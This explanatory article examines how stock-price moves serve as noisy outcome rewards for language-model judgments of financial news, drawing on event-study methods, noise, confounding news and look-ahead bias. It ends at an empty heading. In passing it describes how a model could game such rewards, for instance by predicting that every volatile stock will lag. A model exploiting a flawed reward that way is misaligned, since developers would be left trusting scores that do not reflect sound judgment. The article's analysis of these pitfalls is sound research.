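# When real-world outcomes are too noisy to serve as reward for model judgments

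## What does it mean to reward a judgment by what happened next?

Outcome-based reward scores an AI model's judgments against later events. A judgment is a rating, direction or probability that the model gives for a case before anyone knows how it will turn out. Developers wait, look up what happened, and score the model against it. They could instead score the model against a qualified person's answer, but later events don't depend on anyone's opinion, and developers don't have to pay for them. However, many of these events depend mostly on luck, so it is unclear what a model can learn from the resulting scores.

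Suppose a company publishes its quarterly results an hour before the stock market opens, and a language model reads the announcement and answers whether it is good or bad news for the share price. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), a study of how language models read financial headlines, used nearly the same question and allowed three answers (good, bad or uncertain). If the model answers "good", it looks right if the shares rise 2% once the market opens and wrong if they fall 2%.

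In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran this example at scale. At 09:15 New York time, fifteen minutes before the open, they gave several models the latest news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US firms. Each model rated how each company's stock would perform against the market and its sector over the next five trading days, on a nine-level scale from a very large fall to a very large rise. The test ran from January to July 2026 and covered 13,748 cases in which a company had relevant news before the open.

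### Checking a judge and training one

A developer can use the price move for validation or for training. Validation tests whether a model is a good judge without changing it, while training changes the model so that it scores better next time.

In an early validation exercise, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked ChatGPT to label headlines from October 2021 to December 2023 as positive, negative or neutral, with no training on share prices, and compared the labels with the returns that followed. Buying the stocks GPT-4 labelled positive and selling those it labelled negative earned an average of 0.38% a day before trading costs. Labels from the older and much smaller GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT had almost no predictive value, so the returns could be used to rank the models' judgments. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured that profit from the open to the close,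 but Dehkordi and colleagues found no predictable movement after the open in their 2026 data. The difference in companies may explain part of this, since the earlier effect was stronger among small firms. That effect was also already shrinking by 2023.

Training on outcomes usually means reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, explains it with a thermostat that starts out knowing nothing. It switches the heater on and off at random, receives a higher score when the room is near the target temperature, and gradually settles on heating the room when it is cold. The score is the reward. The rule for choosing what to do in each situation, written as a set of probabilities, is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the average reward as large as possible:

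$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a)\,]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the situation, a is the action and r is the reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. A rollout is one prompt with one sampled answer.

In the running example, the prompt contains the announcement and the question, and a simple outcome reward would be +1 for a correct direction and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the developer samples four rollouts for the same announcement, and three end with "good" and one with "bad". If the shares then fall, the "bad" rollout gets +1, the other three get −1, and training makes the model more likely to answer "bad" for similar announcements. This happens whether the news was bad or the shares fell for some unrelated reason, because the reward contains no information about why the price moved.

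Mathematics and programming do not have this problem, because a program can check a proof or run code and get the same result every time. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, extended the method to real events such as elections and court decisions. Their model stated the probability that an event would happen, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% receives −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training, so a reward that depends a good deal on chance can still improve a model.

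Training can also take other forms. Dehkordi and colleagues also trained their own model, Laya-Fin, by showing it news from 2024 and 2025 with the actual five-day price move as the correct answer. Either way, chance matters more in training than in validation. Validation needs one average over thousands of cases, in which good and bad luck largely cancel. Turtel and colleagues updated their model after every 32 events, and luck cancels much less over so few.

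### Outcomes and expert labels

An expert label is a qualified person's answer for a case. For the announcement above, it might be a financial analyst's verdict that the results are good news. Outcomes and expert labels differ in cost.

A developer cannot compute a reward until the outcome is known. Share prices settle within minutes or days, but the questions in *Future-as-Label* took from days to several weeks to resolve. Developers can avoid the wait by using events that are already over, but the model must not have learned the answers from its training text. Turtel and colleagues therefore used only events that resolved after their model's knowledge cutoff, which left them with 5,120 training questions.

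Expert labels cost money. *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes a listing from Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, that offered experienced financial advisers and accountants $90 to $150 an hour to design and test AI systems. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). If an adviser needed five minutes per announcement, labeling the 13,748 cases in the Dehkordi test once would take about 1,150 hours and cost between $103,000 and $172,000 at Mercor's rates. Five minutes is a guess, and reading a full earnings report carefully would take longer. The price moves that followed the announcements are included in any market data subscription.

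Both standards contain errors, but of different kinds. An outcome depends on everything else that happened to the company that day. Someone also has to determine what the outcome was, which is easy for a share price but harder for a news event. Turtel and colleagues used a second language model to do this, and they note that its mistakes add noise. An expert's judgment is largely unaffected by the day's luck, but it may be wrong, and colleagues with the same training may make the same mistake. Which standard gives better labels for financial news is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the developer wants the model to be good at.

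Some systems learn from both recorded decisions and later outcomes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a model that proposes treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model learns by imitating the actions that clinicians recorded at the time. A separate component learns to estimate the value of each action from what later happened to the patient.

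### Noise and bias

An outcome can contain two kinds of error. Noise is chance variation that averages out over many independent cases, while bias is systematic error that remains no matter how many cases one collects.

Suppose five companies publish equally good results, each worth a 1% rise in the share price, and a model correctly rates all five as good news. Other events also affect the share prices that day, such as a large shareholder selling, a competitor struggling or oil getting cheaper. The table gives invented figures for the five price moves. Its last column shows what a scorer would measure by starting too late, after the shares have already made four-fifths of their response to the news.

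| Company | Effect of the news | Noise | Price move | Price move, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% | −3.0% | −2.0% | −2.8% |
| B | +1.0% | +1.8% | +2.8% | +2.0% |
| C | +1.0% | −0.6% | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| D | +1.0% | +3.1% | +4.1% | +3.3% |
| E | +1.0% | −1.3% | −0.3% | −1.1% |
| Average | +1.0% | 0.0% | +1.0% | +0.2% |

The judgment about company A was sound, and a loss followed. The same is true of company E. An outcome reward would punish the model for both. Over all five companies, however, the average move is exactly what the news was worth. (The noise cancels perfectly here only because the example is small and tidy. In real data it cancels approximately, and slowly.)

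The late start causes a different kind of error. It removes 0.8 percentage points from every case, so the average is 0.2% with five companies and would still be near 0.2% with five thousand. More data would only make the scorer more confident in the wrong figure. Something similar can happen in practice. Dehkordi and colleagues tested three commercial models whose ratings correlated with the price move between the previous close and the open, but not at all with the move after the open. A scorer who started from the opening price would have concluded that these models cannot interpret the news.

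### How much of a price move is signal?

The table treats each price move as a sum:

$$y = s + n$$

where y is the outcome, s is the signal (the effect of the news) and n is the noise. Economists make a related split. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, divide a stock's return into the part one would have expected anyway and the remainder, which they call abnormal. Subtracting the expected part removes some of the noise. It does not remove all of it, because the abnormal part still includes whatever else happened to the company.

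The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. It is the square root of the mean of the squared deviations from the average, and for the five noise figures in the table it is about 2.2%. Kothari and Warner calculated the standard deviation of daily returns for US-listed firms between 1990 and 2002. It averaged 5.3% across firms, with 1.4% for the least volatile tenth and 11.8% for the most volatile tenth. In 1985, Brown and Warner found 2.6% for firms on the two main New York exchanges. The returns of large companies tend to vary less than those of small ones.

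The signal is small compared with these figures. Kothari and Warner put the typical effect in studies of short periods at 1% or more. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) used a language model to label headlines as good or bad, then measured each stock's return relative to the market on the next day. The average move in the direction of the news was 0.79% after bad earnings news and 0.52% after a company raised expectations for its future results.

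Correlation expresses how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that they lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that neither is any help in predicting the other along such a line. If signal and noise are unrelated, the correlation between the signal and the outcome depends only on their standard deviations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

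This is the best score a perfect judge of the news could expect. Suppose half of all announcements are worth +1% and half −1%, so the signal has a standard deviation of 1%, and the judge always knows which is which. If we treat the historical volatilities as pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, we get the following results.

| Stocks | Daily noise | Sound judgments that the price contradicts | Correlation for a perfect judge |
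|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest tenth, 1990–2002 | 1.4% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Brown and Warner's 1985 sample | 2.6% | 35% | 0.36 |
| Average firm, 1990–2002 | 5.3% | 43% | 0.19 |
| Most volatile tenth, 1990–2002 | 11.8% | 47% | 0.08 |

For the average firm, then, a judge who never makes a mistake would look wrong more than two times in five.

Real models score lower still. In the 2026 test, Dehkordi and colleagues ranked each day's stocks by the model's rating and by the actual move, and averaged the correlation between the two rankings over all days. The commercial models averaged 0.074 to 0.077 for the overnight move and about 0.04 for the whole day. The overnight figure may overstate how well they forecast, because trading before the open starts at 04:00 and part of the move had already happened when the models read the news at 09:15. Laya-Fin had scored 0.065 for the whole day in the last quarter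 of 2025, and the researchers chose it as their main model partly for that reason. On the 2026 data it scored 0.020, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. By a related measure, Dehkordi and colleagues found that same-day news, as the models read it, explained between 0.25% and 0.82% of a stock's daily variance. A correlation this low can't by itself show whether the models read the news badly, or read it well and the news accounts for little of the day's movement, so the remaining 99% is not necessarily noise.

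### Why share prices are the best-studied case

Most outcomes that a developer might use as a reward are private, rare or slow. Share prices are public and exact to the cent. Those of 500 companies supplied nearly fourteen thousand usable cases in seven months, whereas a national election supplies one case every few years. Studies going back to the 1980s have found that prices respond to company news within minutes, which leaves less time for unrelated events to interfere.

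Economists have also spent decades measuring how noisy these prices are, and few other real-world outcomes have had their noise examined as thoroughly. Their main tool is the event study, which examines how share prices behave around a particular kind of corporate event. Its basic format dates from a 1969 study of stock splits by Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll. Kothari and Warner counted 565 papers with event-study results in five journals between 1974 and 2000. Other research tests the method itself. Researchers pick stocks and dates at random, so the average effect should be zero, and check how often the method detects an effect anyway. They then add an artificial effect of known size and check how often the method detects it.

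The reassuring results apply mainly to short periods. Kothari and Warner consider event studies over a few days fairly trouble-free, but they quote with approval a warning that "the analysis of long-run abnormal returns is treacherous". Over a year or more, a small error in estimating the return expected without the news can grow as large as the effect of the news.

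## How is a stock's reaction to news measured?

An event study compares a stock's return after the news with the return it would have earned without the news. Nobody can observe that second return, so researchers estimate it from other data.

### The steps of an event study

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the standard procedure. The researcher first identifies the event date, called day 0, which is the first day investors could trade on the news. If a company publishes before the market opens, day 0 is the day of the announcement. If it publishes after the close, day 0 is the next trading day, so a database that records only the calendar date puts the event a day too early. Newspaper dates can be a day too late, because investors may have heard the news before the previous day's close. Researchers usually handle this uncertainty by measuring the reaction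 over two days.

The researcher then chooses two periods. The event window is the days over which they measure the reaction. The estimation window is an earlier period that shows how the stock normally behaves. MacKinlay used the 250 trading days before the event window. The two windows should not overlap, because the reaction would then affect the estimate of the normal return, and subtracting that estimate would remove part of the reaction.

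The abnormal return of company *i* on day *t* is its actual return minus its normal return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - E(R_{it} \mid X_t)$$

Here X is whatever information the researcher uses to estimate the normal return, such as the return of the whole market that day. Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window, from day t₁ to day t₂, gives the cumulative abnormal return. The researcher then averages it over all N events:

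$$CAR_i = \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} AR_{it} \qquad\qquad \overline{CAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} CAR_i$$

The last step is to ask whether chance alone could have produced an average this far from zero. The test statistic divides the average by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average:

$$z = \frac{\overline{CAR}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\,\sigma_i^2}}$$

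L is the number of days in the event window, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the company's daily abnormal returns in the estimation window. If the news has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The formula assumes that the companies' abnormal returns are independent, an assumption that does not hold when many events share a date.

MacKinlay applied the procedure to 600 quarterly earnings announcements made between 1989 and 1993 by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index. He counted an announcement as good news if earnings were more than 2.5% above the average analyst forecast, and as bad news if they were more than 2.5% below it. The 189 good-news announcements had an average abnormal return of 0.965% on day 0, with a standard error of 0.104%. That average is 9.28 standard errors above zero, so the average reaction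 is beyond reasonable doubt. But the noise in a single announcement is about 1.43% (the standard error multiplied by the square root of 189), which is larger than the average reaction.

An outcome reward for a single answer depends on one company and one announcement. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* examined how the standard test performs in such cases, using US stocks from 2000 to 2007, and found that it was poor at both avoiding false alarms and detecting real effects. The paper recommends a test based on quantiles, which compares the event-day figure with the actual spread of abnormal returns instead of assuming a bell curve. This test accounts for the noise more accurately, but the outcome remains just as noisy.

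### What would the stock have returned anyway?

What may be the first published event study skipped this question. In 1933 James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls, without adjusting for what the market was doing. Later researchers developed several ways to set the normal return:

- The constant mean return model uses the stock's own average return in the estimation window.
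- The market-adjusted model uses the market's return on the day, as if every stock moved one for one with the market.
- The market model fits a straight line, R = α + βRₘ + ε, to the stock's and the market's returns in the estimation window. Beta (β) is the amount by which the stock tends to move when the market moves 1%, alpha (α) is its average return when the market is flat, and ε is the remainder.
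- Factor models add further common influences, such as the return of the company's industry or the difference between the returns of small and large companies.

Suppose the company in the running example rises 2% on the day of its announcement. Its average daily return over the previous 250 days was 0.06%, and the market model gives an alpha of 0.01% and a beta of 1.4. A factor model with the same alpha gives coefficients of 0.9 on the market and 0.6 on the industry. The table shows the abnormal return on a quiet day, when the market and the industry both rise 0.1%, and on a strong day, when the market rises 1.2% and the industry 1.8%. All the figures are invented.

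| Model | Normal return, quiet day | Abnormal return, quiet day | Normal return, strong day | Abnormal return, strong day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 0.06% | +1.94% | 0.06% | +1.94% |
| Market-adjusted | 0.10% | +1.90% | 1.20% | +0.80% |
| Market model | 0.15% | +1.85% | 1.69% | +0.31% |
| Market and industry | 0.16% | +1.84% | 2.17% | −0.17% |

The choice hardly matters on the quiet day, but on the strong day it changes the measured reaction from a large gain to a small loss, and a reward for the correct direction would also change sign. Several of the language-model studies described above score stocks against the market, which is close to the method in the second row.

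Much of this difference disappears in an average over many dates. MacKinlay ran his 600 announcements through two of the models (standard errors in brackets):

| Announcements | Day 0, market model | Day 0, constant mean | 41 days, market model | 41 days, constant mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news (189) | +0.965% (0.104) | +1.034% (0.130) | +2.38% | +2.31% |
| No news (173) | −0.091% (0.098) | −0.164% (0.124) | −0.05% | −0.55% |
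| Bad news (238) | −0.679% (0.098) | −0.643% (0.131) | −1.26% | −0.88% |

The two models differ by at most 0.08 percentage points on day 0, but by up to half a percentage point over the full 41-day event window, which runs from 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after.

The market model's advantage on day 0 is precision. Its standard error for good news is a fifth smaller than the constant mean model's, because it removes the part of each return that came from the market. A researcher using the constant mean model would need about 56% more announcements to match it. The gain is large here because the Dow companies are big and tend to follow the market closely. According to MacKinlay, adding more factors usually helps little, because they explain little that the market does not. The exception is a sample of companies from one industry or of similar size, so a developer who trains a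 model only on technology news has good reason to include a technology index.

### Every test is also a test of the model

An abnormal return in an event study may mean that the news moved the price or that the estimate of the normal return was wrong. Kothari and Warner call this the joint-test problem, because a test of whether the average abnormal return is zero also tests the model used to calculate it and statistical assumptions such as independence between companies. The data alone are not enough to separate these explanations. Kothari and Warner also quote the economist Eugene Fama's conclusion that "all models for expected returns are incomplete descriptions" of average returns.

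How much this matters depends mainly on the length of the event window. An error in beta adds an error to the abnormal return equal to

$$(\beta - \hat\beta) \times R_m$$

where β is the true value and β̂ the estimate. Kothari and Warner take a stock with a true beta of 1.5 and an estimate of 1.0. Stocks return about 0.05% on an average day, so the mistake is worth roughly 0.025% a day, a fortieth of a typical 1% effect. Over a year of 250 trading days, however, the same mistake adds up to about 6%. The effect of the news does not grow in the same way, because most of it arrives in the first day or two.

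These figures are for an average day. If the market rises 3% on the day of the announcement, the same beta error shifts the measured reaction by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the typical effect. Such errors largely cancel over many unrelated dates, but a reward calculated from one announcement contains the whole error.

Long windows also make beta harder to estimate. Kothari and Warner point out that many corporate events follow unusual performance. For example, companies tend to split their stock after a run of good returns. A company's risk changes with its performance, so a beta estimated before the event can be badly out of date. For long studies, Kothari and Warner advise estimating risk from returns after the event and controlling for company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and recent price trends. Economists disagree about why these characteristics predict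 returns, but the reason doesn't matter for an event study, because stocks with the same characteristics share the effect whether or not they had news.

### How long should the event window be?

If prices respond slowly, a short window misses part of the reaction and biases the result. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also more noise. When daily abnormal returns are independent, the noise grows with the square root of the number of days. The next table applies this rule to MacKinlay's good-news announcements, using his market-model averages and the 1.43% daily noise calculated above.

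| Event window | Average abnormal return | Noise in a single case | Return divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.97% | 1.43% | 0.67 |
| Days 0 to 1 | 1.22% | 2.02% | 0.60 |
| Days 0 to 5 | 1.16% | 3.50% | 0.33 |
| Days 0 to 20 | 1.38% | 6.55% | 0.21 |

Stopping after day 0 would miss about a fifth of the two-day reaction, probably because some companies published after the market closed. Including day 1 is worth the slight loss of clarity if the researcher wants the full size of the effect or does not know the time of the announcement. Extending the window past day 1 adds noise to each case and barely changes the average.

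Part of the reaction can also come before the announcement. The good-news companies had gained 1.00% in abnormal returns over the preceding 20 days, and MacKinlay concludes that investors learned some of the news gradually. A window that starts on day 0 therefore measures only the reaction to what was still a surprise. That is the right quantity for judging whether an announcement is good news for the share price, though it may understate how good the results were for the business.

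Post-earnings-announcement drift is the tendency of a share price to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise for weeks or months. Kettell, McInnis and Zhao call it the oldest and most famous anomaly in accounting and finance. Strong drift would make a one-day window systematically understate the effect of earnings news. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, found that prices now reflect the surprise on the announcement date. He reports that large stocks have shown no drift since 2006 and that drift disappeared only recently for microcaps, the smallest listed companies. According to Kettell and colleagues, the usual explanation is that trading became easier and hedge funds began to act on earnings surprises more aggressively.

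Two papers from 2025 disagree with Martineau and report that drift persists. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes a reply by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who attributes the disagreement largely to microcaps, very small companies that make up about 3% of the market's value but a large share of its companies. He rebuilt the drift strategy from one of the papers with US data from 2001 to 2024. With all stocks included, the average return had a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error, like z above) of 2.18. Without microcaps it fell to 1.43, below the usual threshold of about 2. Neither figure suggests a large effect that a short window would miss, though 1.43 does not prove that drift is absent. For large companies, one or two days should be enough. A developer who includes microcaps should check whether their prices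 are still moving a week later.

Daily prices are too coarse for some purposes, since a model may read the news minutes after its release. Grégoire and Martineau (2017), in *How Is Earnings News Transmitted to Stock Prices?*, studied trading after the close, when few people buy or sell. They found that prices absorbed earnings surprises mostly through changes in the quotes at which traders offered to buy and sell, and less through actual trades. After good surprises, asking prices rose quickly and bids followed more slowly. A scorer who uses the last trade could therefore be using a price from before the news. Very short windows leave less room for confounding news, but Casini and McCloskey (2025), in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions*, show that even a 30-minute window around a policy announcement does not establish cause and effect unless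 further conditions hold.

### Volatility rises when the news arrives

The test statistic's estimate of noise comes from the estimation window, when nothing special was happening, but returns usually vary more on the day of an event. Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen (1991), in *Event-study methodology under conditions of event-induced variance*, cite several studies in which the standard deviation at the event was 1.2 to 1.5 times its normal level, and one study of companies buying back their own shares in which it was more than 3.5 times its normal level.

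A test that uses the normal level will then count ordinary event-day variation as an effect. It rejects the hypothesis of no effect when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true standard error is 1.5 times the assumed one, that threshold is only 1.31 true standard errors from zero, and the average crosses it by chance about 19% of the time instead of 5%. If the true standard error is 1.2 times the assumed one, the false-alarm rate is about 10%. In a simulation, Boehmer and colleagues drew 250 samples of 50 stocks each, added artificial events whose effects differed between companies, and found that even small increases in variance made the most common tests reject too often.

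Their remedy has two steps. They first divide each company's abnormal return by its standard deviation in the estimation window, so that volatile stocks do not dominate:

$$S_i = \frac{AR_{i0}}{\sigma_i}$$

(The full version also adjusts σᵢ for the uncertainty in predicting outside the estimation window.) They then measure how much these standardized returns vary between companies on the event day itself, and use that spread for the test:

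$$z = \frac{\bar S}{s_S / \sqrt{N}}$$

where S̄ is the average of the standardized returns and s_S is their standard deviation. In the simulations this test rejected at about the right rate when there was no average effect, and it detected real effects as well as the older tests did.

Some of the extra variation is useful for checking a model's judgments. Kothari and Warner note that a rise in variance is indistinguishable from an event affecting companies differently, and earnings announcements do affect them differently. The average abnormal return on day 0 across all 600 of MacKinlay's announcements is about 0.01%, because the reactions to good and bad news cancel out. The reactions show up in the averages only after someone sorts the announcements into good and bad news. A model that labels announcements as good or bad does this sorting, and the difference in average abnormal return between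 its two groups shows how well it did.

### When does an abnormal return measure the effect of the news?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, reexamine the method using economists' current tools for studying cause and effect. They define the target as the average difference between the affected companies' actual returns and the returns those companies would have had without the event. The effect on other companies may differ.

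For events on a single date, they show that the usual abnormal return misses this target by

$$(\alpha - \tilde\alpha) + (\beta F_t - \tilde\beta F^o_t)$$

even with unlimited data on unlimited companies. F stands for all the common factors that moved prices on the day, and Fᵒ for the factors that the researcher included. The symbols with a tilde are the values that the researcher's incomplete model settles on. Extra companies don't help because the omitted factor moves all of them on the same day. The error is also largest when markets are most turbulent.

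The estimate can still be reliable if either the companies that have the event or the dates of the events are random. When the companies are random, they have the same average exposure to every factor as the rest, so simply comparing their stocks with others gives the right answer even on a volatile day. With random timing, the factors average out over many dates to their ordinary daily values, which are tiny next to a typical reaction, so nearly any model works for a short window.

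Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu illustrate this with simulated returns for 500 companies, about 50 of which have an event whose true effect is exactly 3%. Returns depend on the market and on a company-size factor, but the researcher's model includes only the market. When the event dates are random, the average error is −0.07 percentage points. When events tend to fall on days when the size factor is high, the error is 2.71 points, so a 3% effect looks like 5.7%. Comparing the companies that have the event with other stocks removes the error if chance decides which companies have it, but leaves an error of −0.52 points otherwise.

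Actual data show the same contrast. A company's shares tend to rise when its addition to the S&P 500 is announced. These announcements fall on many different dates, and five methods gave estimates of the rise between 3.22% and 3.43% for the 2000s. By contrast, the news that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary leaked on a single date during the financial crisis, November 21, 2008. An earlier study had found that financial firms with connections to him gained. These firms had an average beta of 1.43, against 0.83 for the financial firms in the comparison group. The S&P 500 rose 6.5% on the next trading day, so the gap in beta alone would produce a difference of about 3.9 percentage points between the two groups' returns.

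As an alternative, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu propose synthetic control. Instead of naming the factors, the researcher searches for a weighted portfolio of unaffected stocks that closely tracked the affected companies before the event:

$$\min_{\omega \ge 0} \sum_{t\,<\,\text{event}} \Big( R_{s,t} - \sum_j \omega_j R_{j,t} \Big)^2$$

R with the subscript *s* is the average return of the affected companies, and ωⱼ is the weight on unaffected stock *j*. The portfolio's return after the event serves as the normal return. If the portfolio matched the companies' exposures before the event, it should still match them afterward, including exposures that nobody has identified. A related method, generalized synthetic control, uses statistics to extract the common factors from the returns of the unaffected stocks.

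In a simple comparison, firms linked to Geithner through his schedule gained 2.6% relative to other financial firms. Synthetic control reduced the estimate to 1.6% when the comparison portfolio could include only financial firms, and to a statistically insignificant 0.4% when it could include any US stock. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer the wider pool because it matches the firms' betas better. That is reasonable, but if banks in late 2008 shared risks that other companies did not, the narrower pool would be safer, and some of the effect would remain.

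Researchers put little trust in any of these models over long windows. An error of 0.1 in beta produces a bias of about 1.8% over three years, nearly half the size of one published estimate of the three-year effect of mergers on the buyer (−4%). Compounding adds to the problem because a volatile stock grows more slowly than a steady portfolio with the same average daily return, by roughly half the difference in variance. If the daily standard deviation is 2.6% for the stock and 1% for an index, the typical shortfall is about 7% a year even without news. A model rewarded for predicting which stocks will beat the index over a year could therefore score well by predicting that every volatile stock will lag.

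For such questions, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer a natural comparison group. In long bidding contests for the same target, the losing bidder's shares show roughly how the winner's would have performed without the merger. Measured against the losers, the winners' shares declined slightly. Most of the models and ordinary synthetic control gave a much larger decline, while generalized synthetic control came closest to the result from the comparison with losers.

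Synthetic control has a mixed record outside mergers too. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, ran more than 134,000 studies of invented events in US states with 13 methods, and no method was consistently best. Their data are not share prices, but their advice to run placebo tests still applies. Before using a scoring procedure to reward a model, a developer can run the whole procedure on randomly chosen dates without news, where the average abnormal return should be close to zero.

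## What else can make a judgment and a price move agree?

Placebo tests on dates without news can expose errors in the normal return, but they can't show why a judgment matched the price on a day with news. The judgment may reflect a correct reading of the news, but it may also reflect a price move that the article mentioned, a bias toward a stock that was rising anyway, or an outcome that appeared in the model's training text. Other news and investors' expectations can also produce false matches or make a sound judgment look wrong.

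### Other news on the same day

Suppose the company in the running example publishes good results in a press release that also raises its forecast for the year and discloses a lawsuit. The results add 1% to the share price, the forecast adds another 1% and the lawsuit takes away 4%, so the shares fall 2%. An outcome reward would penalize a model that read only the results and correctly judged them good, and would reward a model that misread them as bad. The forecast and the lawsuit are confounding news, meaning other information that moves the price within the same event window.

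US courts run into this problem in securities fraud cases, where investors usually rely on an event study to prove that a false statement, or its later correction, moved one company's share price. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, argue that the method transfers badly from research to court. Researchers average over many companies, so unrelated price movements largely cancel, but a study of a single company has nothing to average. *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?*, their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of a 4% fall. The event may have caused 2.5% of it and unrelated trading the other 1.5%, or the event may have caused a fall of 5% that an unrelated gain of 1% partly offset. Brav and Heaton see no mathematically precise way to tell these cases apart. (They also warn that low statistical power inflates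 the effects that such studies do detect.)

Courts nevertheless ask expert witnesses to estimate how much of an observed price fall the fraud caused and how much had other causes. Some judges have rejected the estimate, in one case as "a judgment call as to confounding information without any methodological underpinning". Brav and Heaton think that judges expect too much precision and should accept more kinds of evidence, including studies of similar events at many companies. A reward for a single answer has the same weakness as the evidence in these cases.

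The effects of some confounding news can be separated. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, point out that when two announcements come at different times of day, intraday prices can show the reaction to each. If one press release contains both earnings and other news, intraday prices can't separate the two reactions. An expert can instead estimate from past data how strongly the company's shares respond when earnings differ from analysts' forecasts, subtract that response, and attribute the rest, which still includes all of the day's noise, to the other news.

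A developer with thousands of cases can also drop every day when the company had other news. This is simple, but many companies publish results and forecasts together, so it may remove the most informative cases. Comparing the company with similar firms removes the effect of industry-wide news, though a competitor's share price contains little information about a lawsuit against this company. Companies with similar results and no lawsuit are a better comparison, since their price moves indicate how much the results alone affected the share price.

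Often the easiest solution is to have the model read the whole press release and judge its overall effect on the share price. The forecast and the lawsuit are then part of what it judges, and only news from elsewhere is confounding.

The timing of other news is sometimes deliberate. Fisch and colleagues note that when courts rely on event studies, executives have an incentive to publish a damaging correction together with other information, so that nobody can measure the correction's effect. If companies regularly announced lawsuits alongside good news, the average price reaction to a lawsuit would understate the damage, and collecting more cases would not remove the bias.

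### News that investors already expected

A share price responds to the difference between the news and what investors expected. If profits rise 15% when investors expected 20%, the results are good for the business, but the shares may still fall. A model that answers "good" has judged the results themselves rather than how they compare with expectations, so a fall in the price doesn't show that the model was wrong.

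Expectations can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose investors think a company has an 80% chance of winning a contract worth 10% of its share price, so the price already includes 8% for the contract. The shares will rise 2% if the company wins and fall 8% if it loses. The average move is zero:

$$0.8 \times 2\% - 0.2 \times 8\% = 0$$

If nothing else moves the price, a model that uses only the odds and always predicts a win gets the direction right in 80% of such cases. With a reward of +1 for the correct direction and −1 for the wrong one, it averages 0.6 for repeating what investors already believed. A reward equal to the return would average zero. Rewards that ignore the size of the move are therefore more prone to this problem.

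In the lawsuit against the oil services company Halliburton, bad news coincided with a fall in the share price, but the court did not accept that the news explained the fall. Investors claimed that false statements had kept the price high by confirming what the market already believed. As Fisch and colleagues explain, an event study finds nothing on the date of such a statement, because investors learn nothing new from it, but it can find a fall when the truth comes out. Halliburton's shares did fall by an unusual amount on August 9, 2001, one of the dates on which the investors said the truth had come out. However, the court found that the same information had been released less than a month earlier without a significant price change, and it declined to certify a class for the August date.

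The usual control is to measure the surprise, as MacKinlay did when he sorted announcements by how far they were from analysts' forecasts. A developer can put the forecasts in the prompt and ask the model whether the results are better or worse than investors expected. This works less well if the forecasts are out of date, because investors may have learned more since.

### Articles written because the price moved

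Journalists often write about a company because its shares have moved. The tone of the article then matches the price move even if the article contains no other information about the company.

Headlines that report the price move itself are easy to find in the data that researchers use. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) includes a headline reporting that the chipmaker AMD's stock was sinking and its competitor Xilinx's was soaring after news of merger talks. A model can label this headline bad for AMD and good for Xilinx without knowing anything about mergers. If the scorer uses the whole day's return, which includes the moves the headline reported, both labels will look correct.

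The control is to record when the article came out and start measuring the return afterward. For headlines that appeared between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m., Glasserman and Lin measured the return from that day's close to the next day's close. For overnight headlines, they measured it from the next open to the next close. The timestamp has to be for the version of the text the model reads, because editors sometimes rewrite headlines after the market has reacted.

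Starting late also discards the immediate reaction to real news, so the right starting point depends on the text. News articles need the later start, but for a company's scheduled results the scorer can safely start from the last price before publication, because the company did not write them in response to that day's trading.

A model can learn the recent trend from a headline that mentions a price rise. If trends tend to continue or reverse the next day, the model can predict returns from the trend and ignore the news. Removing headlines that mention price moves would show how much of the model's score comes from the trend.

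### Favoring stocks that were rising anyway

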